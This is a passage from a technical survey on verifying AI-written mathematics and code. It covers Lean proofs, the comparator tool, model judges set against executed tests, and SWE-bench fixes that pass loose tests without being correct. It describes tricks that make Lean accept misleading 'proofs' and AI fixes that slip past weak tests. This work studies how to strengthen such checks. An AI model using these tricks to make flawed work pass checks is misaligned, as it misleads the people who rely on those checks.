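|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

PRoSFI more than tripled the share of sound outputs compared with rewarding only the final answer, without lowering accuracy. Chen, Zhou and Zhang write that requiring complete Lean proofs lowered both accuracy and soundness, but in their results both fell only on the harder set and rose on the other.

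The soundness figures depend on the model judge. The researchers checked its verdicts by hand on only 20 outputs and found them accurate, if slightly too strict on PRoSFI's outputs. Modest errors by the judge would not explain a gain this large. However, the puzzles came with their premises already in formal notation, which removes most of the translation problem in JURY-RL. PRoSFI also checks only the listed steps, not the prose, so a response whose only flaw is in the prose can still earn the full reward.

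### Theorem Prover as a Judge: using Lean to select training data

*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to sort AI-written solutions before training. Two versions of GPT-4o solve each problem, and GPT-4o translates the steps of each solution into Lean. The result is "verified" if every step passes, "false" if Lean refutes a step, and "error" if the translation fails to run.

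A Lean error does not count against the solution. GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. These retries raised the share of translations that ran from 60% to 87%. Leang and colleagues warn that giving up after one failure would bias the data towards simpler problems. Their figures support this, since the average translation length rose from 731 tokens at the first attempt to 1,343 at the fifth.

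The verdicts determine how the system uses each pair of solutions:

| Lean's verdicts | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Both verified | Examples for the model to imitate |
| One verified, one false | A preference pair, which trains the model to favour the verified solution |
| Both false | Discarded |

Of 2,000 generated problems analysed, 71.5% were judged verified or false. Another 23.1% failed while GPT-4o was translating the question or checking that translation, and 5.4% failed while it was translating the solution. Discarding the problems that failed avoids the need for a fallback reward like JURY-RL's, but the resulting dataset favours problems that are easy to translate.

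A mathematics graduate checked 54 solutions that had received a verdict. Lean had accepted 5 of the 19 wrong solutions (26%) and rejected 3 of the 35 correct ones (9%). The published counts for a model judge, o1-mini, are 12 of 22 wrong solutions accepted (55%) and 7 of 32 correct ones rejected (22%). The number of correct solutions should be the same for both judges, so at least one set of counts is wrong. Lean accepted wrong solutions much less often than o1-mini, but the sample is small and leaves out every solution that Lean could not process.

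The final dataset had 3,508 solutions. Training on it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.4% to 83.8%, and two repeat runs gave similar results. Training the model only to imitate the verified solutions lowered accuracy to 81.6%, so the improvement depended on adding the preference pairs. Leang and colleagues did not train a model on pairs sorted by o1-mini, so they did not test whether Lean's more accurate verdicts produced a better model.

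## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics papers: results with and without Lean proofs

OpenAI released two sets of AI-written mathematics papers in 2026. Every result in the August set has a Lean proof, but more than half of the 722 papers in the October set came without any Lean code. A person or a natural-language verifier has to check those papers. A verifier's accuracy on the papers with Lean proofs may not predict its accuracy on the papers without them.

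### The August and October releases

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing problems, in fields ranging from sphere packing to group theory. An internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. The model also translated each argument into Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the ten main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`. Willison (2026) put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

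For the October set, OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The papers report progress on 372 of them, about one in eleven. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was sharing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more as it obtained them. It warned in its repository notes that results without a Lean version might contain errors, as Alex Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

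The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI revised 14 other papers, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026). The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

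The papers with Lean proofs are probably more reliable than the rest, but the withdrawals add little evidence for this because they all came from one error. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would more likely than not have been in one of those.

### What a reader must still check

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to interpret Lean code that accompanies a paper in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises Buzzard's four questions:

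1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet checked the October papers systematically in this way, but saw no reason to expect failures.

The first question needs the most human judgment. Here is a version of one of Buzzard's examples:

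```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 3 ≤ k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because defining a statement doesn't assert that it is true. Someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake. As miniF2F showed, a true statement weaker than the paper's theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

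The October set contains many narrower statements. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, believes that a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

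In a more recent case, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's usual smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, which the Lean proof does not establish.

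Labelling every October paper with Lean code as "proved" would therefore claim too much for about one in eight of them. The partial Lean code is still useful for labelling the intermediate results it covers.

Even a statement that looks right may depend on definitions that nobody has checked. Mathlib lacks some of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, so one proposed Lean statement of it relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The Lean statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement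 was right.

That is reasonable evidence against a definition that wrongly leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and Lean would not accept a proof. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list that covers more groups is easier to prove complete.

Programs can detect some other faults. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, wrote seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. One is honest, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Different checks catch the six dishonest files:

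| Trick | Files | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definition or type | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| Added axiom or placeholder | 2 | `#print axioms` and rules on which axioms to allow |
| Code that skips the kernel | 1 | Replaying the proof through the kernel |

A misleading definition can be very simple:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

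theorem one_is_prime : IsPrime 1 := by
  intro d h
  exact Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

The definition leaves out the condition that a prime must be greater than 1. Every step of the proof is valid, so a second kernel would accept it too.

### How comparator works

Comparator automates much of this checking. The trusted file it works from, called the challenge file, contains the intended theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the file could be:

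```lean
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (x y z k : ℕ) (hk : 3 ≤ k)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) :
    x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k := by
  sorry
```

A second file, the solution, has a theorem of the same name with a full proof. Comparator replays that proof through the kernel. It also compares the two statements and every definition they use, and rejects the solution if anything differs. Finally, it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which rules out `sorry` in the solution.

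If someone hid a false definition of exponentiation among a million lines of code, the solution's statement would no longer match the challenge, so comparator would reject it. A reader who trusts comparator therefore needs to read only the challenge file and any definitions it imports from outside Mathlib. Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalization problems uses comparator to verify solutions automatically. This works well partly because the organisers mostly choose problems they can state with existing Mathlib definitions.

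Someone still has to compare the challenge file with the paper. OpenAI's repository has a folder of comparator challenges, which includes the Lean file for the Lech paper. If that proof passes, comparator will have confirmed only Corollary 5.4. A text search of the August repository finds `sorry` even though the proofs are complete, because the challenge files in this folder contain it on purpose.

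Kernel bugs could still make comparator give wrong results. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and, in its strictest mode, with four others. One of the four, con-leche, has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradictory set of theorems, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Breitner, who supervised the work, had AI translate con-leche into a second programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

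### The Riemann hypothesis

Torres reports that Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only as Lean code, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two of the 175,187 files contain all the claimed results, and the rest contain the proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote their own challenge file, which imports only Mathlib, to compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement without relying on Alpöge's wording. Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check on university servers, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. An independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the main theorems depend on.

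These checks establish that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. Rubinstein used AI models to write a 265-page draft guide in ordinary mathematics. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements, none of which it proves outright. Lean has not checked the guide's reasoning, so a natural-language verifier's judgment of the guide would have to be checked against something else. A much shorter Lean proof of 76,000 lines, which appeared five days after the first, may make a readable account easier to write and check.

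### Why formalized papers are a poor sample

The October papers with Lean proofs would provide little information about how often a natural-language verifier accepts flawed papers. An argument with a fatal error can't become a Lean proof unless someone repairs it, so a set of formalized papers will contain very few false theorems, and a verifier that passed everything would do extremely well on it. The set could still show how often a verifier rejects good papers, if the written proofs match the Lean ones.

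Researchers could plant errors in copies of the formalized papers. But the verifiers' measured error rates would still apply only to the mathematics that is easiest to formalize, where Mathlib already has most of the definitions. Models may also be better at judging those subjects, because they have probably seen more complete proofs there. One of the three withdrawn papers concerned the Hodge conjecture for Weil classes, and Mathlib lacks definitions needed even to state the Hodge conjecture.

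Here is an example with invented numbers. A verifier checks 300 formalized papers and a copy of each with one planted error. It rejects 5% of the originals and accepts 10% of the flawed copies. It then checks 400 papers without Lean proofs, 40 of which contain a serious error. It rejects 10% of the correct papers and accepts half of the flawed ones.

| Papers without Lean proofs | Predicted from the formalized papers | Actual |
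|---|---|---|
| Correct papers passed | 342 of 360 | 324 of 360 |
| Flawed papers passed | 4 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All papers passed | 346 | 344 |
| Flawed share of the papers passed | 1.2% | 5.8% |

The verifier passes five times as many flawed papers as predicted, but its overall pass rate is almost exactly as predicted, so nobody could detect the problem from the pass rate alone.

Experts could find the true rates most reliably by reading a random sample of the papers without Lean proofs. Because OpenAI plans to keep adding Lean proofs, researchers could also do a partial check with less work, by recording a verifier's verdicts on the remaining papers now and comparing them with Lean's results as those arrive. This check would still leave out the papers that are hardest to formalize, much as the problems Lean couldn't settle were missing from JURY-RL's training.

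### Judging a paper that Lean can't yet check

For proofs that are hard to translate into Lean, Barkallah and colleagues keep the structure of a formal proof but write it in ordinary language. Their method, pseudo-formalization, divides a proof into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof. A graph records which modules use the conclusions of others, and it can't contain a loop, because a loop would make the argument circular. A second structure records shared assumptions, so a section can introduce a vector space *S* once and later modules can refer to it.

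The method has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules. It can then compare the new version with the original and patch any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module's full premises and the conclusions of the modules it uses, which it assumes are correct.
3. In another call, the model reads all the objections and gives a verdict at the level of strictness the user has chosen. It may ignore typos, for instance.
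4. The system repeats the whole process several times and accepts the proof only if every run accepts it.

In one olympiad proof, an early module shows that a set *S* can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later module uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign, which doesn't follow. For example, {1, −2} meets the first condition but has members of both signs. When the earlier result was stated explicitly beside the later argument, the model detected this error and rejected the later module.

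Dividing the proof keeps each check short even when the whole argument is long, which should help because models tend to perform worse on long inputs. Pseudo-formalization also avoids one cause of the repairs that make many Lean translations unfaithful. Nothing has to compile, which should make the model less likely to correct a false step, though it may still hide a gap while rewriting. However, a fallible model replaces Lean's kernel, so an error can pass the check even when the rewrite is perfectly faithful.

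### Results on research papers with known errors

To test the method on research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 papers posted online between 2023 and 2025. Each paper's authors later posted an update with a comment about correcting a lemma, theorem or proposition. A program and a small model found candidates, and the researchers checked them by hand. The benchmark records the locations of 109 errors. A verifier reads each paper and lists where it finds mistakes, and another model decides which of these match the recorded locations.

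Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with a direct judge, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. Even when the findings of eight runs were combined, both methods missed roughly 40% of the recorded errors and flagged several places per paper that matched no recorded error. Pseudo-formalization found more of the recorded errors and made fewer unmatched flags. It kept this advantage with a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers.

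Some of the unmatched flags may mark real errors, because authors disclose only the mistakes they know about and choose to mention. If a verifier flags five places in a paper and one matches a recorded error, its measured precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 20%. If two of the other flags mark unreported errors, the true precision is 60%. Barkallah and colleagues therefore treat the measured precision as a lower bound.

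The recorded errors also vary in severity. In one published example, the author's note mentions only "Minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1", which could mean little more than typos. In another, the authors say that a lemma's proof is wrong and that they no longer know whether their main result is true. Because the benchmark records only the locations of errors, a verifier gets credit for flagging the right lemma, even for the wrong reason. Every paper in the benchmark has an acknowledged error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a verifier would reject a correct paper.

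A smaller benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, records what each error is. It has 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, 13 flawed and 3 correct, in which expert referees reported 24 errors. Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so the hardest cases to judge may be missing. In this test, both methods first checked that the proof addressed the assigned problem, an informal version of comparator's check that statements match.

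In a single run with GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalization found 66% of the 24 errors (about 16), and the direct judge found 54% (about 13). Their precision was almost the same, at 77% and 76%. The difference of three errors is suggestive but could easily be due to chance.

Additional runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to only 71%. If the runs had missed errors independently, two of them together would have found 1 − 0.34² ≈ 88%. They evidently tend to miss the same errors, perhaps partly because they all used the same rewritten version of each proof in this test. Several passes by the same verifier are therefore much weaker evidence than reports from the same number of independent referees.

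Pseudo-formalization could also use Lean code that covers only part of a paper. For the Lech paper, the Lean proof of Corollary 5.4 could establish that module's conclusion, so the verifier could concentrate on the argument from the corollary to the main theorem. A person or a second model would still have to confirm that the Lean statement and the module's conclusion mean the same thing.

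## STEP-KTODER: a model judge compared with executed tests

Code is easier to check than a proof because a computer can run it without first translating it into Lean. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this advantage to run the kind of control experiment that LeanPRM lacked. Their method, STEP-KTODER, trains a code-writing model on labels from executed tests. They then repeated the training with a model judge's verdicts in place of those labels.

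### From a program to labelled functions

The training problems come from TACO and APPS, two public collections of programming exercises with reference solutions and test suites. The system handles each problem as follows:

1. A model rewrites the reference solution as several small functions. The researchers keep the rewrite only if it still passes the problem's tests, as 5,018 of 8,599 did.
2. The model writes four to six test inputs for each function. Running the reference function on them supplies the expected outputs, so the model never has to guess those.
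3. The system empties the functions, and the model in training fills them in again, eight times.
4. The system puts each new function into the reference program, leaves the other functions unchanged, and runs the tests. The function gets a label of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If it has no usable test, it gets no label.
5. The system also runs each complete new program on the problem's original tests.

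One of the published examples is a scheduling problem. Each task takes one interval, and two tasks of the same type must have at least *n* intervals between them. The program has to find the smallest number of intervals needed. A simplified reference solution is:

```python
from collections import Counter

def count_types(tasks):
    return list(Counter(tasks).values())

def min_intervals(tasks, counts, n):
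    top = max(counts)
    ties = counts.count(top)
    return max(len(tasks), (top - 1) * (n + 1) + ties)

def least_interval(tasks, n):
    return min_intervals(tasks, count_types(tasks), n)
```

The model being trained left `len(tasks)` out of the maximum in `min_intervals`. For the tasks A, A and B with *n* = 0, its function would return 2, although three tasks need three intervals. A test with that input gives `min_intervals` a label of 0. The other two functions can still pass, because the system tests `least_interval` with the reference version of `min_intervals`. The complete program passed the problem's original tests, so those tests evidently did not catch this fault.

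Training on the complete program's label alone would make all three functions more likely, including the faulty one. This is how KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), the method that STEP-KTODER extends, would treat the program. STEP-KTODER adds a loss for each labelled function:

passed: 1 − σ(*β*(*r* − *z*))

failed: 1 − σ(*β*(*z* − *r*))

Here *r* is the logarithm of how much more probable the function's text has become since training began, and *z* is a reference value for how far the model has moved overall. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how sharply it responds. Reducing the loss raises the probability of functions that passed and lowers the probability of functions that failed.

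Much of the benefit seems to come from conflicts like the one in the scheduling program. When the researchers ignored the conflicting function labels, nearly all of the gain over KTO disappeared.

### Replacing the tests with a judge

The judge was GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI. It read each function and its tests, without running them, and predicted whether the function would pass them all. On a sample of 88,469 functions, its predictions matched the test results 73.2% of the time. It wrongly accepted 5.9% of the functions that failed the tests and wrongly rejected 47.8% of those that passed.

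Nechnech and colleagues then trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the judge's labels, keeping all other settings. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on five of their seven benchmarks:

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench Full | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 61.9 | 35.6 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| KTO, complete programs only | 83.5 | 62.4 | 36.7 | 11.5 | 11.6 |
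| STEP-KTODER, test labels | 83.5 | 63.0 | 36.7 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| STEP-KTODER, judge's labels | 81.7 | 63.5 | 35.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 |

With the judge's labels instead of test labels, the model solved 14 of the 148 problems in BigCodeBench Hard rather than 19, which is slightly fewer than the untrained model solved. It would have done better without any function labels. A difference of five problems could be due to chance. That is less likely given that three training runs with test labels all scored 12.8%, but the researchers report only one run with the judge's labels.

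### Why the overall agreement depends on the mix

If *p* is the share of functions that pass their tests, then

agreement = 0.522*p* + 0.941(1 − *p*).

An agreement of 73.2% implies that about half of the sampled functions passed. In this model's training data, passing labels outnumber failing ones by about 2.5 to 1, and at that ratio the same two rates would give an agreement of about 64%. If 80% of functions passed, agreement would be about 61%, well below the 80% that a judge could reach by passing every function.

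For 1,000 functions of which 800 pass, the expected verdicts are:

| Test result | Judge predicts a pass | Judge predicts a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 418 | 382 |
| Failed | 12 | 188 |

When this judge predicts a pass, it is right 97% of the time, but two-thirds of the functions it predicts will fail actually pass. Even with the training data's mix of passing and failing functions, more than half of its "fail" labels would be wrong, and training on each wrong one makes the model less likely to generate a working function. Keeping only the judge's "pass" labels and leaving the other functions unlabelled would have removed most of the wrong labels, but also the negative labels that let STEP-KTODER penalise a faulty function in a passing program.

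### Why the judge was so strict

The set-up may have contributed to the false rejections. GPT-5.4 mini received one function at a time, without the other functions called in its code. For example, it might predict that `least_interval` from the scheduling program would fail because `min_intervals` was missing, although the tests ran with every function in place.

The judge also had to give its label before a one-sentence reason. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested the effect of this order on models reviewing Verilog, a language for describing hardware. For three models that normally gave short answers, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling them to trace the logic before deciding brought the total gain to 11 to 16 points, mostly through fewer false rejections.

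Judges of code are often strict, though. Mahmud's 12 models saw equal numbers of correct and faulty designs, and rejected correct ones 325 times while accepting faulty ones 59 times. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) sorted the reasons five models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of cases the model claimed broadly that the logic was wrong, often without an example, and in 14% it added a requirement that the task didn't contain.

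Newer models reject fewer correct programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's study with six recent models. When asked only for a verdict, these models rejected 14.9% of the programs labelled correct, compared with an average of 41.9% for the original five. Nechnech and colleagues call executed tests "necessary" for their method, but they tried only one small judge with one prompt. A stronger judge that could see the whole program and reason before giving its verdict might do much better.

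### Using test results to correct the threshold

Test results could also make an existing judge less strict. GPT-5.4 mini returned only 0 or 1, but a judge can instead give a probability that the function passes. Researchers can then compare these probabilities with test results and choose the cut-off for a pass. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the first row resembles GPT-5.4 mini:

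| Cut-off for a pass | Passing functions accepted | Failing functions accepted | Difference (*J*) | Wrong labels per 1,000 if 80% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 6% | 0.46 | 396 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 15% | 0.60 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 0.45 | 170 |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the cut-off with the highest *J*, and here that cut-off is 0.3. This choice doesn't depend on how many functions pass. Maximising balanced accuracy gives the same cut-off, because balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1)/2. A cut-off of 0.1 would produce fewer wrong labels in this mix of functions, but it would accept nearly half of the faulty ones. The better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does in training. Collot and colleagues also advise using separate labelled data to choose the cut-off and to measure the judge.

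If every function has tests, it is simpler to run them and skip the judge. Calibration is useful when only a sample of the functions has tests, provided the sample resembles the rest. It can't help if the judge gives working and broken functions the same probability.

Test results can correct an estimate of how many functions pass, even without a new cut-off. If the judge accepts a share *y* of the functions, the true share is (*y* − 0.059) / 0.463, where 0.463 is GPT-5.4 mini's *J*. For example, if it accepts 43%, about 80% actually pass. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

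### Could the tests be wrong instead?

GPT-5.4 mini had to predict the results of particular tests, so weak tests do not explain its wrong predictions. However, a function can pass weak tests and still be incorrect. In one published case, the only usable test for a function that matches pairs of shoes was an empty list. The function passed, although it was wrong for other inputs. A judge that called the function incorrect would have been right, even though its verdict disagreed with the test result.

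In the first of two main checks on the tests, Nechnech and colleagues made 27,958 small changes to the reference functions, such as reversing a comparison. The tests rejected 92.6% of the altered versions, but natural mistakes may be harder to catch than these changes.

Second, they took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions. Replacing the failing functions with reference versions repaired 74.9% of the programs, while replacing the same number of passing functions repaired only 1.2%. The 74.9% figure is good evidence that a "fail" label usually marks a real fault. The 1.2% figure is weaker evidence for the "pass" labels, because the functions that had failed were still in the program.

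The tests would have to miss more than half of all faulty functions to account for all of the judge's apparent false rejections. About 71 of every 100 labelled functions in the training data pass. If 47.8% of those were really faulty, the tests would have missed 34 faulty functions and caught at most 29. In the check with altered functions, the tests missed 7.4%.

The judge also agreed with the function tests on about 52% of passing functions, whether or not the complete program passed its original tests. If the judge had noticed faults that the function tests missed, it would probably have rejected more of these functions in the programs that failed.

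Faulty tests can explain most of the disagreement when a judge rejects few programs. Farrag first measured a false rejection rate of 10.6%, using stronger tests than Jin and Chen's. A search for valid inputs that made the supposedly correct programs fail then found faults in 79 of them. Correcting the labels lowered the rate to 3.7%, which may be slightly too low because the search concentrated on programs that the models had rejected.

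### CodeJudgeBench

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used test results to compare 26 judges. Strong models of the time wrote several solutions to each of 1,055 contest problems. A solution counted as good if it passed every test and bad otherwise. The judge had to choose the good solution from a random pair of one good and one bad.

The benchmark has 5,352 pairs in three tasks. Judges choose between two solutions, two repairs of a faulty program, or two proposed test cases. A test case is good if its expected output matches the one in the original dataset. Jiang and colleagues had to drop problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, so the benchmark leaves out some of the easiest and hardest problems.

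A random choice would be right half of the time. Some of the results were:

| Judge | Solutions | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |

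The first four models reason at length before answering, and this seems to have mattered more than size or special training as a judge. All of these models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current judges can do.

The paired format also hides the kind of error that GPT-5.4 mini made. A judge that considers both solutions wrong still has to choose one, so it can choose correctly even if it is far too strict. Jiang and colleagues had ten judges score each solution separately from 1 to 5, and the two solutions tied about half the time. If a coin toss settled the ties, QwQ-32B would choose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 77% when it saw both solutions together. But a system that labels training data usually has only one solution to judge.

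### How verdicts change with presentation

Reordering two programs or removing their comments may change a judge's verdict but doesn't affect test results. In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Jiang and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging makes the comparison fairer, but a user who asks once still gets a verdict that depends partly on the order.

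Some judges were also relatively better at assessing code from one model than from another. Removing comments had a smaller effect, lowering average accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%. Comments can help a reader understand code, so this drop doesn't show that the judges were superficial.

Irrelevant notes can have a much larger effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) told judges, for example, that one answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia while the other was plain, without changing either answer. With this note, a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between test cases fell from 77.5% to 62.5%.

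### What a test-based key cannot reward

CodeJudgeBench covers only whether code works. If two programs pass every test, its answer key gives no basis for ranking the more readable one higher.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, instead compared 13 LLM judges with the choices developers made while working. The best judges matched those choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, even after the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the options. In chat, judges favoured longer explanations of code than developers did. In code completion and editing tasks, they gave too little weight to clarity.

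In one example, a function had to count, for each day, the consecutive earlier days with a share price no higher than that day's. The developer chose a version that set the first day's value explicitly, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred a version that left it implicit. Running tests could not show which is better. Developers also disagree with each other. On 30 shared examples for each kind of task, the majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice between 67% and 83% of the time.

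Tests can also depend on requirements that the judge is not given. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 32% of the false acceptances it analysed to missing context, such as an object that the code had to use to pass the tests. More reasoning about the function alone would not have supplied that information.

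## SWE-bench: test results compared with human review of code

SWE-bench is a benchmark of bugs and feature requests from real software projects. Its tests check changes to large codebases, whereas STEP-KTODER's tests checked short functions. The projects' maintainers can review the same changes, so researchers can compare test results with human decisions.

### How the tests reach a verdict

Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on GitHub, and from the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that resolved it. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the change, and writes its own fix. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, two sets of tests then decide the result:

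1. Tests that fail on the old code and should pass once a fix resolves the issue.
2. Regression tests, which passed both before and after the original change and should still pass if the fix breaks nothing else.

In SWE-bench, the model's fix must pass all of the tests, which the model doesn't see. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

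Developers wrote these tests to go with one particular fix. When they are used to check a different fix, they can be too loose and pass a wrong fix, or too strict and fail a correct one.

SymPy, the mathematics library, provides an example of a loose test, which Wang, Pradel and Liu describe in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, a bug made it refuse real coordinates too, because `im(c)`, the imaginary part of a coordinate `c`, then counted as true even if it was zero. Here are simplified versions of the original fix and one by an AI tool called CodeStory:

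```python
# Original fix
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary point")

# CodeStory's fix
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    raise ValueError("imaginary point")
```

The original fix checks whether a coordinate's imaginary part is actually nonzero. CodeStory's fix skips the check when evaluation is off, so it lets imaginary coordinates through. It passed the tests because none of them used imaginary coordinates with evaluation off.

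OpenAI gives an example of a strict test from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue was a request for Pylint's diagrams to use a program's type hints. The original fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working fix that gives its helper a different name fails with an import error before any test can check what the fix does.

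### Recounting the fixes that passed

EvalPlus showed in 2023 that short programs often pass only because a benchmark has too few tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 first to write tests for untested code near the original fix, then to write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests and add tests to catch them.

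The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 fixes that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 top-ranked coding agents. Of these fixes, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Some of the rejected fixes may have been correct. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the original fix. They revised or removed these tests before producing the figures above. When they excluded all 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 fixes, about 15% of the total.

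Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false rejection rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of valid fixes that the tests reject. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected fixes by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that missed edge cases, but had no category for correct fixes.

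One of Yu and colleagues' examples is debatable. The issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and 25 fixes failed it because they didn't convert the password to text first. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't cover such passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably accept some of those fixes.

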